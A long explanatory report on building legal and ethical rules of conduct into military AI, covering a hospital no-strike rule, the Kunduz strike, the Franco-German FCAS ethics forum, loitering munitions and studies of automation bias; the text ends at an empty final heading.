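# Building a code of conduct into military AI and proving that it is obeyed

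## What it means to build rules of conduct into a weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recognise objects in sensor images, rank possible targets, steer drones and munitions, and advise the officers who order attacks. The rules that govern these acts still apply when software does part of the work. They come from international law, national policy and the orders for a particular operation, and together they form the code of conduct that a military system must obey. A state can rely on the operators to obey the code, or it can build rules into the system so that the system cannot easily break them. If it builds them in, it must then show the authority that approves the weapon, and perhaps also the public, that the system obeys them.

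### The rules

The rules of conduct are based on the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. Most of what matters for targeting is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Its duty of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may target a tank but not the civilian bus behind it. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

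Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, so a force may destroy a truck full of ammunition but ordinarily may not flatten an occupied apartment block to reach it. The duty of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel an attack that proves unlawful, for instance if families move into the building next door and the expected harm becomes excessive. Precautions are also part of customary law, as the aid organisation Diakonia notes, so they bind states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States.

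Rules of engagement are orders from a state to its forces on when, where and how they may use force in a given operation. They often permit less than the law does. Soldiers on a peace operation, for example, may have to hold their fire until someone shoots at them, although in open war the law would let them attack enemy troops on sight. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission on military AI, describes commanders following such orders in consultation with legal advisers. The orders also give investigators a standard to apply when someone deviates. Policy adds more general limits. The European Defence Fund, for example, will not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of human targets, according to Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, the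 US Military Academy's centre on the law of war.

The running example in this report is a rule against striking within 300 metres of a hospital. The figure is invented, but rules of this type are realistic. The law protects a working hospital from attack but doesn't specify a distance. A commander or a ministry picks one so that nobody has to make the legal judgement afresh under fire. Setting a distance also turns that judgement into something a computer can calculate.

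Much of the law is hard to treat that way. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) gives the example of the duty to give "effective" advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". No text defines an effective warning or lists the circumstances, and the drafters left the wording open on purpose because war is unpredictable. Sari and Evans also distinguish a program's factual determinations, such as labelling an object as a truck, from its legal ones, such as labelling the truck as a military objective. The people in charge remain answerable for both.

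Proportionality is probably the hardest duty to code. Mako treats it as a requirement that a system can predict collateral damage, but proportionality compares that damage with the military advantage, which someone still has to value. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into a system's architecture at all.

### Discipline and design

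The hospital rule addresses a real danger. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired for half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew believed it was firing on a Taliban-held building some 400 metres away that roughly fitted the same description. MSF had supplied the right coordinates, and the hospital was correctly on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list. The hospital also had no recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily see at night. About eleven minutes after the first shots, US officials learned that the aircraft was hitting a hospital, but the firing continued for another nineteen minutes. MSF later put the death toll at 42.

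The existing code of conduct already forbade all this. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out that the law and the rules of engagement required adequate precautions, and that the investigators thought the crew should have presumed the building to be civilian.

CENTCOM (2016) lists the suspensions, removals from command and letters of reprimand that followed, and then extra training on the rules of engagement and related guidance for more than 9,000 personnel. These measures are operator discipline, which relies on orders, training and punishment. The command also had the no-strike list loaded into aircraft systems before take-off, so that crews would depend less on radio contact. That is a small step towards built-in compliance, meaning rule-following produced by the design of the system rather than the discipline of its operator.

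Safety engineers have long preferred designing hazards out to relying on procedures and training. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks ways of reducing a hazard from most to least effective. The ranking, as reproduced by the defence-purchasing reference site AcqNotes, begins with designs that remove the hazard, followed by design changes that lessen it and then by engineered safety devices. Procedures and training come last, and AcqNotes describes them as open to human error and staff turnover. For the two gravest classes of hazard, a written warning cannot be the only protection without a waiver. The Kunduz investigators cited fatigue and a high operational tempo among the causes, which fits this ranking fairly well.

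The analogy has limits. The standard deals with accidents, and engineers can usually agree on what counts as one, but lawyers may disagree about whether a strike was disproportionate. A built-in rule can also block a lawful attack. With a radius of 300 metres, the hospital rule would have protected the MSF compound and still allowed an attack on the Taliban-held building. With a radius of 500 metres, it would have ruled out attacks on both, and a trapped patrol calling for air support might have been harmed as a result. A trained person can recognise such an exception, but software can do so only if a designer foresaw it.

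### Five places for one rule

Engineers can train a model to follow the hospital rule. They can show an image classifier thousands of labelled pictures so that it learns which buildings are hospitals, or reward a language model that drafts strike plans for refusing plans too close to one. Such a model need not contain anything that corresponds to a line of code with the number 300 in it. Training produces a tendency to follow the rule, and testers can only estimate its strength by sampling, for example by counting how many of a thousand unseen hospitals the classifier recognises. Common limits of machine learning, according to GC REAIM, include that models may do badly on inputs unlike their training data and that people cannot easily tell how an input led to an output. A classifier that had learned to look for red crosses would have had little evidence that the building at Kunduz was a hospital.

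Decision logic is the explicit part of the program. For example, the program may permit release only if the aim point is at least a required distance from every known hospital on a list. Anyone can read such a rule, but the coded distance has to be larger than the distance in the order. Suppose the order requires 300 metres. The system's estimate of the aim point may be wrong by up to 10 metres and the listed coordinates by up to 15, and the weapon may land up to 25 metres from where it was aimed. In the worst case these errors add up to 50 metres, so the program must require 350. The program must also check where the weapon is actually pointing. At Kunduz this check would have stopped the attack, while a check on the location of the intended target would have cleared it.

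The decision logic usually also contains a confidence threshold, the minimum certainty a classifier must report before the system treats an object as a target. Mako describes designs that abort automatically when confidence drops below this threshold. No treaty sets this minimum. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject treating the certainty needed for an attack as a single threshold, arguing that this neither reflects targeting practice nor captures the balance in the law. A state or designer therefore chooses the threshold, and a classifier that reports 95 per cent confidence is not necessarily right 95 times in a hundred.

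A separate monitor is a much simpler program that checks the main one. It calculates the distance from the aim point to each hospital and blocks the weapon's release if any hospital is too close, whatever the main software recommends. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which can veto each proposed use of force, is one example. Engineers can examine a few hundred lines of monitor code far more thoroughly than a large neural network. But if both programs use the same hospital list, neither will protect a hospital that is missing from it.

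A physical interlock stops the weapon regardless of what any program commands. For example, a relay in the firing circuit might close only while an independent navigation receiver places the munition inside an approved box that planners have drawn at least 300 metres from every known hospital. This version is the hardest for a software fault to defeat, but it is also the crudest. The box cannot adapt to a field hospital that opens after launch. Jamming can also leave the receiver without a position, so the designer must decide in advance whether the weapon then stays disabled or continues without the check.

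The last place to build in rules is the operator's interface. A map can show a red circle around each hospital, and the console can require a second confirmation before an attack inside it. The Lieber Institute article mentions mandatory re-confirmation in high-risk areas as one possible failsafe. The no-strike list that US aircraft began to carry after Kunduz is another example. Such an interface can guarantee that the warning appears, but the operator's response again depends on discipline, and people who see many false warnings tend to click through them.

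### The form of a guarantee

In all of these places, the rule gives only a conditional guarantee, of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". For the coded version of the hospital rule, the property is that the weapon never lands within 300 metres of a hospital. The assumptions include that the list of hospitals is complete and current, that errors stay within the stated bounds, that the processor runs the approved program, and that the weapon cannot fire without passing the check. At Kunduz, the no-strike list was right about the hospital, but the assumption that the people aiming the gun could consult it failed.

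Simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on the assumptions. If engineers have proved the conditional statement itself, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails:

P(violation) ≤ P(*A*₁ fails) + … + P(*A*ₙ fails)

If a proof rests on five assumptions and each fails on one mission in a hundred, up to five per cent of missions fall outside the proof, even if the code is perfect. A failed assumption need not lead to a violation, so the violation rate may be much lower, but the proof doesn't help to estimate it.

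Outsiders can learn which assumption failed only if someone publishes the findings. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributed the deaths of at least 175 people at a school in Iran on 28 February 2026 to a US "targeting error". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that in mid-July members of Congress were still demanding the results of the military's investigation. Those results matter because an outdated list, a wrong coordinate and an ignored warning would each need a different fix.

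### Verification, validation, certification and weapons review

Verification checks whether engineers built the system as specified. For the hospital rule, they might test the release function on a million simulated aim points, or prove mathematically that it never returns "permit" when a listed hospital lies within the coded radius.

Validation means checking that the specification itself is right, because a program can pass verification and still carry out the wrong rule. It covers whether 300 metres is enough for this warhead and whether the list includes clinics and tents. It also covers legal exceptions. A hospital from which fighters attack can lose its legal protection after a warning, and a rule based only on distance does not account for that.

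Certification is a formal decision by an authority, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. It adds a signature and someone to hold responsible, but it covers only those requirements. For example, certifying that a weapon is airworthy does not establish that it will avoid attacking hospitals.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review, in which a state examines whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A favourable review does not settle whether each later attack is lawful. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of such a review, and that the problem lies mainly in how the military used them.

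### The "by design" labels

The phrase "by design" comes from civilian technology governance, as in the familiar "privacy by design". The most prominent version in military debates is "responsible by design", the motto of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at a 2023 summit in The Hague. Its seventeen commissioners and their chair, Byung-se Yun, published their report in September 2025. They define responsibility by design as integrating ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage of development, throughout a system's life and in the institutions that use it. They acknowledge as forerunners a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson and Alan Winfield on standards for ethical design, Yasmin Afina's work on humanitarian law in the development of targeting software, and a "Lawful by Design" initiative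 from the legal consultancy Article 36 Legal.

This definition covers much more than built-in compliance. One of the commission's three guiding principles concerns training and institutional support for the people involved, which amounts to operator discipline. A weapon could therefore satisfy a good part of the programme without any coded rules of conduct, such as one about hospitals.

Mako uses "compliance by design" in a narrower sense, closer to engineering, in which distinction becomes an accuracy benchmark for sensors and targeting algorithms and accountability becomes an audit log. "Lawful by design" has no settled meaning. Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that it could refer to legal texts translated into code, legal reviews during the design phase or standards for industry. They add that compliance also depends on how and where a force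 uses the system. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* ties "trust by design" to testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors.

"Ethics by design" differs from all of these in its source of authority, since a ministry can write its own ethical principles but not the law of armed conflict. Sari and Evans found that the British defence ministry's main directive on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on legal matters. They worry that a company may follow the ethical guidance faithfully, spend years on a product, and deliver something that the armed forces cannot lawfully use.

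## The Future Combat Air System: turning ethical principles into design requirements

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) let European engineers consider rules of conduct before anyone had settled the design. France and Germany launched the programme in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) put its cost at €100 billion. The plan combined a crewed fighter with drones called remote carriers and a "combat cloud", a secure network that merges sensor data and passes on commands. AI would help find and identify targets so quickly that people would have little time to check the results. In 2019, the German partners began to ask how ethics and law could shape the technology.

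Airbus Defence and Space, the lead company in Germany, and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE convened an expert panel, the FCAS Forum. Officials from the German defence and foreign ministries took part, along with academics, non-governmental organisations and churches. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, by Wolfgang Koch and Thomas Grohs, lists seven meetings between September 2019 and March 2023. Koch is FKIE's chief scientist, and Grohs was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS. The panel decided at its first meeting to work transparently and concentrate on engineering, and it later put minutes and slides online. Airbus was both designing the system and co-hosting the panel on its ethics, and nothing in those minutes and slides gives the panel power to stop a design.

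### Eight uses of AI and one checklist

Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers wrote the forum's first technical paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*. They describe the goal as turning ethical demands into working requirements and linking them to the rules of engagement, which they call "ethics by design".

They began with eight uses of AI: mission planning, target recognition, building a shared picture of the battle, flight control for swarms, threat assessment and weapon aiming, cyber defence, operator training, and cutting life-cycle costs. The last three seemed relatively harmless to them, but they found that they could not strictly divide the uses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, because the functions depend on each other. For example, a false identification can enter the shared picture and from there the mission plan.

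The engineers then tried out the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist from 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. Its seven chapters cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, diversity, societal well-being and accountability. According to slides in the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the list has 131 questions. One asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, and another whether developers keep asking users if they understand its decisions.

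Azzano and colleagues applied ALTAI only to target recognition, and used only its chapters on transparency and accountability. About 90 per cent of the questions were fully applicable, meaning that they made sense for a military target recogniser, not that the recogniser would have done well on them. The team left human oversight and technical robustness for later, although a certifier would probably start there. ALTAI's questions are also largely about procedures, so a developer can truthfully answer yes to the audit question without knowing how often the software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher.

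### From values to requirements

IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, goes further than a checklist by describing a process for deriving requirements from values. Koch's *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* sets out this process in ten principles. A project team studies where people will use the system and consults those it may affect, including critics. The team looks for the values at stake using moral theories about consequences, character and duty, and a philosophical or spiritual tradition from the region concerned. It then breaks each core value into qualities a product can have and traces each quality to technical features.

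Koch's slides include an example by Sarah Spiekermann, a Vienna professor who taught the method to the forum. In her example of a talking teddy bear, well-being is the value, a humanlike manner is the quality, and speech recognition is one of the features. The team records the results as "ethical value quality requirements" in a register where auditors can trace them. Company leaders must publicly endorse the chosen values and be willing to drop a product on ethical grounds.

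For a target recogniser, the value might be civilian life, the quality might be a low rate of mistaken identifications, and the feature might be a second sensor that has to agree with the first. A certifier could use the written record of how the value led to the sensor. But the process doesn't determine how low the error rate must be. It treats law as an outer boundary, so the team still needs someone to work out what the law requires of the recogniser.

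According to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), IEEE 7000 might not be fully applicable to FCAS, and members hoped to help shape a related standard. The forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) repeat the doubt and add that IEEE 7000 was originally for non-military applications. Neither these minutes nor Koch's slides contain a value register for FCAS.

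Koch's slides also list the properties of what he calls mature AI. Such a system is predictable and reproducible, evaluates its own results critically, tolerates unknown inputs, adapts to changing missions, and loses performance gradually. It is also explainable, which he regards as the basis for approval, and complies with a code of conduct.

Engineers can test several of these properties directly. They can check reproducibility by running the same input twice and comparing the outputs, and gradual degradation by blurring the images step by step and plotting the error rate. They have no comparable test for compliance with a code of conduct until someone expresses the code in measurable terms. Koch names the lack of a specification of the desired behaviour as an obstacle to certifying AI, but he insists that ethical and legal compliance must be an integral part of certification.

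### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In April 2021, the forum decided to build a simulator in which soldiers could experience an AI targeting aid. Airbus hired FKIE and the company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions for the work. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the goal was to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

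*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes the simulated mission, in which the soldier operates the sensors of a remote carrier flying ahead and has to find and identify the vehicles of an enemy air defence unit. In the scenario Koch and Grohs presented, the enemy has gathered SA-22 batteries, which are truck-mounted missiles and guns, around Affoltern in Switzerland. Their crews may cover the weapons with tarpaulins. Many civilian trucks and trucks of the soldier's own army look like SA-22s, and some SA-22s are mounted on German-made military trucks. A mistake could therefore kill a civilian driver or the soldier's comrades.

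The software highlights each relevant object on the screen and labels it with a vehicle type and a certainty level. The soldier can then open a confirmation dialogue, where a magnified image shows which parts of the vehicle the software recognised. Another display shows the confidence for each type of sensor and which sensor was decisive in classifying the object as "hostile". The dialogue also checks the object against the rules of engagement, as far as deterministic algorithms can do so, and the soldier confirms that this check has taken place.

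The magnified image is an example of explainable AI, methods that help people understand how a model reached its output. If the software classifies a truck as an SA-22 and highlights only the tarpaulin, the soldier has good reason to doubt the classification. If it highlights a radar, the soldier can look for the radar. But the highlighting shows only what influenced the classification, which may still be wrong, and a plausible picture may lead soldiers to trust it too much. Koch warns that soldiers should not confirm a recommendation simply because they trust the system.

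The dialogue also takes time, and it is optional. Koch and Grohs say the SA-22 takes four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching a missile. A soldier whose drone is within range may well skip the explanation, so an explainability requirement would need to cover how quickly people can use what the system shows them.

According to Koch and Grohs, the demonstrator was meant to reveal ethically relevant requirements for AI and to familiarise users with the technology. Koch's paper names four general requirements but gives no number or pass mark for any of them. The system should provide awareness of the situation, identify responsible options for action, make its suggestions plausible, and withstand failure or hostile interference.

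Koch planned for users to perform the task both with and without AI support, but the paper is a proposal and reports no results. The experiment could have been valuable, especially with a third group that had AI support but no explanations. Comparing the groups' mistakes would show whether explanations help soldiers catch false identifications or merely make them more confident.

The simulator was built. Koch and Grohs list discussions of version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023, but the minutes of those meetings give no error rates, response times or number of participants. The software dealt with recognising combat vehicles, which the forum itself described as a very small part of targeting. Other ideas remained proposals, including Koch's assistant that would handle the simple rules of engagement and leave the complex ones to a person, and his lock that would block all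 automated use of weapons if anyone tampered with the controls.

### From distinction to a number

Koch's paper comes closest to a testable rule when it turns the principle of distinction into a confidence threshold, drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer. The system may classify a target as a combatant only above a certain probability, and it cannot attack automatically below that. Koch notes that military reporting already assigns probabilities to words, with "possibly" below 30 per cent, "likely" from 30 to 90 and "probable" above 90. Simulations, live trials and independent audits would then show whether the system obeys the rule.

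For the SA-22, a testable requirement might state that at least 98 of every 100 objects that the software labels as SA-22s really are SA-22s, under given operating conditions. Testers could check this. If they examined 149 independent labels and found no mistake, they could reject an error rate of 2 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a system that bad would pass only about one time in twenty:

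0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05

Testers can measure the error rate, but they cannot derive the figure of 98 per cent from the law, which does not specify an acceptable rate. Koch himself objects that such a parameter might imply that attacking two civilians in a hundred attacks is acceptable. The reporting vocabulary doesn't help much, because it calls an object "likely" hostile at 35 per cent, when the object is probably not hostile.

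Even an agreed number holds only for a particular mix of vehicles. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of SA-22s and mislabels 1 per cent of other trucks as SA-22s. In a test with equal numbers of both, about 99 per cent of its SA-22 labels are correct. In an area with ten SA-22s and 990 other trucks, it would on average label 9.5 SA-22s correctly and 9.9 other trucks wrongly, so more than half of its SA-22 labels would be false. These figures are invented, but the scenario around Affoltern, with its many similar trucks, presents the same problem. A certificate would have to specify the mix of vehicles as an operating condition, and an enemy can change that mix by hiding among civilian traffic.

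Koch counts proportionality among the principles that engineers cannot currently translate into an algorithm, because it requires a judgement about values, and he sees no technical solution in sight. Even if the software correctly identified an SA-22 beside an occupied apartment block, a person would still have to decide whether to attack. A fixed zone around a hospital is much easier to code, and Koch gives a definable "no fly zone" as an example of a control that engineers could add.

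The forum's minutes also record no answer to the question of what compliance should mean. In October 2022, members asked whether an AI has to understand a rule or only behave in accordance with it. The March 2023 minutes repeat the question almost word for word. The answer would have determined what evidence to collect, because a certifier can observe behaviour but has no established test for understanding.

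### Legal sign-off and European money

Mako's article for the Lieber Institute describes a much firmer procedure at FCAS. He writes that the programme tied Article 36 legal review to its milestones and required formal legal sign-off before major decisions on autonomy, sensors and the limits of engagement. If this is true, lawyers had considerable power, because they could have stopped a design before changes became expensive.

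The forum's public documents do not confirm the claimed sign-off rule. Neither the Airbus engineers' paper nor the minutes of October 2022 and March 2023 mention it, and Koch's 2022 paper refers to Article 36 only as a general duty of states. In March 2023, the panel was still discussing the "guard rails" within which the machine should operate. Contracts or ministry files could contain a sign-off rule that the panel had no reason to discuss. Until someone publishes them, the claim is weak evidence that lawyers controlled the design.

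Mako also writes that the process embedded audit logs, explainable AI modules and fail-safe overrides. These can have existed at most in designs and prototypes, because the programme never reached the phase for building demonstrators of its main components, according to *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026). In September 2025, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not even agreed on the size of the fighter.

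European funding rules are easier to verify and have legal force. The European Defence Fund sets a condition on human control over attacks on human targets, and also requires projects to comply with EU, national and international law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Mako concludes that compliance by design is a contractual requirement for anyone seeking EU funding.

That conclusion seems too strong. A developer could keep a person in control through procedures and training, without building any rules into the weapon. It is also unclear how a condition about human targets applies to a vehicle with a crew, such as an SA-22. The condition covers only projects that the fund pays for, so a government can avoid it by using its own budget. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

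### After the joint fighter

On 8 June 2026, German officials said that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to scrap the joint fighter. Rinke attributes the failure to disputes between Airbus and Dassault over control and specifications, and to the two countries wanting different aircraft. None of the reported reasons concerned AI or ethics. France now plans its own fighter. According to the CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026), Airbus has proposed a largely German consortium, and Germany might instead join the British-Italian-Japanese programme.

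Both governments want to keep the network. A German statement in Breaking Defense's *After the fall of FCAS fighter, Germany eyes ‘realistic’ future projects* (2026) called it the "nervous system" that connects aircraft and drones. On 17 July, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed to define a "European collaborative combat standard" for fighters, accompanying drones, and remote carriers. Archambault calls the continuation of parts of the old programme "illusory". Contracts for the combat cloud and the sensors have expired or soon will, and any further work would have new objectives and possibly new teams.

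The network is the part of FCAS most relevant to the forum's method, because Koch wanted the architecture of the combat cloud to support responsible decisions about weapons. But the July declaration's paragraph on the new standard covers shared interfaces and information exchange, and does not mention human control or rules of engagement. If the standard includes no common format for restrictions, a German commander could mark a protected zone around a hospital and a French drone might never receive it. Even with a common format, the partners would still have to agree on whose restrictions apply. Mako describes a similar problem in NATO task forces, where a system with strict built-in human overrides may have to operate alongside forces that allow more autonomy.

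## Loitering munitions that leave the rules to the operator

While the FCAS partners were still discussing guard rails, other manufacturers were selling weapons that leave the code of conduct almost entirely to the operator. A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area until it has a target, then dives and destroys itself along with whatever it hits. Bode and Watts (2023) report that forces have used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and argue that the weapons set problematic precedents for human control over the use of force.

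### From launch to impact

The FV-014, made by the German arms company Rheinmetall, follows the usual sequence. Rheinmetall's *Successful launch of the FV-014 Loitering Munition System* (2026) describes how a booster launches the 22-kilogram munition from a container, which can be on a moving truck. The wings then unfold, and an electric propeller keeps the munition in the air for up to 70 minutes. An operator at a ground station searches for a target through the munition's sensors and decides whether to attack.

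Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025) describes the final stage of an attack by the Israeli munition of that name. Once the operator has designated a target, the munition's camera locks on to it and guides the dive, at up to 300 knots. Unlike an artillery shell, the SkyStriker can be called off after launch. If civilians suddenly appear, the operator can send it back to circling and attack later, according to Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile*.

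With a weapon of this kind, the 300-metre hospital rule exists only on a map or in the operator's memory. If the operator designates a truck at a hospital gate, nothing in the published design stops the weapon from diving at it.

### Who decides what

The manufacturers describe these weapons as having a "human in the loop", which normally means that a person must authorise each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon may attack unless a supervisor intervenes. Even with a human in the loop, how much of the work that person does before authorising an attack can vary widely.

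The SkyStriker's operator chooses the target, and the software navigates and tracks. The L-Spike 4X, from the Israeli company Rafael, does more of the searching. It can fly 40 kilometres in five minutes and then circle for up to 25 more, according to ASDNews' *Rafael to Unveil L-SPIKE 4X Launched Effect at AUSA 2025* (2025). Army Technology reports that while it circles, recognition software picks out possible targets and relays them to the operator. The operator checks the identification on the video and authorises the dive.

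The Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can search a designated area for nine hours without prior intelligence. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it locates and identifies targets and plans its own attack route, supervised by a person who can abort. Rheinmetall's *Loitering Munition System FV-014* advertises automated routines for everything from navigation to identifying, prioritising and engaging targets, with the operator involved in the decision at all times. An FV-014 operator may therefore be approving a target that software has already identified and ranked first.

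The operator's role can even be a setting. IAI offers "Fully Autonomous operation as an option" on one of its smaller munitions.

### What the public material leaves out

In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Gerald Mako examines the three Israeli weapons and finds video feeds, operator supervision and abort functions, but no sign of fixed, auditable limits for distinction or proportionality. A fixed limit for distinction might be a confidence threshold below which the munition will not dive. It would be auditable if an inspector could read the threshold and check from records that the munition had kept to it. Mako concludes that compliance is "an operator practice, not a technical property of the system".

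His evidence is what the companies and the Israeli military choose to publish. A manufacturer might keep a threshold secret because an enemy who knew it could design better decoys, but outsiders cannot credit a weapon with an unpublished limit. The recognition software must also have some cut-off for deciding which objects to show the operator, but that cut-off does not block an attack.

A limit for proportionality would be harder to supply. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) mentions a rule that Shereshevsky developed with the lawyer Yuval Shany. The law would presume a strike illegal if AI helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed level. Software could check this limit if someone had estimated the harm. Shereshevsky warns that the rule would fail if it encouraged defenders to place more of their soldiers among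 civilians.

### When the link fails

If a loitering munition has no built-in limits, its compliance with the rules depends on the operator's connection to it. An enemy can jam satellite navigation, so the munition loses track of its position, or jam the data link, so the operator loses the video and cannot send commands. IAI advertises the Harop's immunity to jamming of satellite navigation as an answer to "challenges in communication". That immunity keeps the munition on course, but an operator whose data link is jammed still cannot see a civilian or call off an attack.

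Distance can also break the link. The FV-014 has a range of up to 100 kilometres, but its data link reaches only 60. A relay aircraft or a second ground station could cover the rest, but Rheinmetall mentions neither on its product page.

A munition that loses contact could continue to the last authorised target. This would carry out a human decision, but nobody could cancel the attack if it became unlawful. The munition could instead abort automatically, which would protect people near the target but let the enemy stop the attack with any sufficiently strong jammer. IAI and Elbit do not explain in their brochures which option they chose.

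Mako's earlier article for the Lieber Institute, on European industry, lists automatic aborts among the possible failsafes. It also mentions designs that fall back to direct human control under jamming, but this can work only if the control link still works. So even a weapon that leaves the rules to its operator needs at least one built-in rule for when the operator cannot control it.

### Several munitions and a few seconds

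One L-Spike operator can supervise up to four missiles. If all four circle for the full 25 minutes, the operator can give each a little over six minutes of undivided attention. Rheinmetall doesn't state how many FV-014s one operator can control, but the launcher holds up to 18, and Janes reports that one operator can control several launched in a salvo. If one operator had to handle all 18, each would get less than four minutes of undivided attention during a 70-minute flight.

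These averages understate the difficulty of the task, because the attacks may come at once. Rheinmetall advertises simultaneous strikes meant to overwhelm air defences. An operator cannot closely watch several final dives at once, so the abort function would be of little use for most of them.

Even a single dive leaves little time. At 300 knots, the SkyStriker covers about 154 metres per second. Space War's *Elbit debuts loitering munition system* reports that the operator can abort up to two seconds before impact, when the munition is about 310 metres away. If it dives at full speed from one kilometre out, the operator has about four and a half seconds before that cutoff to notice a family leaving a building, understand what is happening and send the command.

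Elbit has also tried to speed up the process leading to a strike. Wise and Parakala's *Elbit Systems develops Find-and-Strike control concept* describes a concept that lets one person fly a scout drone, find a target and attack it with a SkyStriker from the same station. This saves time, but it may also remove a colleague who would have questioned the identification.

### Automation bias

A hurried operator may accept what the software recommends. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image carried a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether the symbol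 had meant enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The experimenters ran 12 rounds with each of 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65 per cent online, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 per cent after the robot disagreed. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model real targeting. It tested memory of briefly shown images, whereas a munition's operator can normally keep looking at the target.

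Soldiers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst.

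In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent, but the advice was correct in many of those rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model. Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

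Other experiments found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shereshevsky and two colleagues gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from the software than from human intelligence officers, especially when expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. This result is relevant to the explanations in the FCAS demonstrator, but it does not show that decisions became more accurate.

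The experiment that most closely matches a munition operator's task comes from Australia. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners at a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared, who might be holding a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried correct AI labels, some false ones and some none. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, though an experiment with 81 people could have missed a small effect.

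These results are compatible if people depend on software mainly when they cannot judge for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the person and relied on what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory to go on. An operator with one munition and a clear picture is probably more like the trainees. Jamming that degrades the picture, or three other munitions that need attention, would bring the same operator closer to the conditions in which people yielded to random advice. None of these experiments tested this directly.

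### Export

Mako reports that 41 countries have imported weapons of the L-Spike family. Shephard's *Elbit Systems wins $95 million contract for SkyStriker loitering munitions* reports five known foreign customers for the SkyStriker. Mako points out that buyers do not automatically get the exporting force's training and oversight with the weapon. If training explains even part of the difference between cadets and civilians, the same munition will be safer with some operators than with others.

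A coded limit would at least come with the munition. The buyer would still have to load its own list of protected sites and its rules of engagement, and might insist on an option to switch the limit off. An exporter could lock the limit on, but then a foreign company would be deciding which attacks an army may carry out.

### The case for the operator

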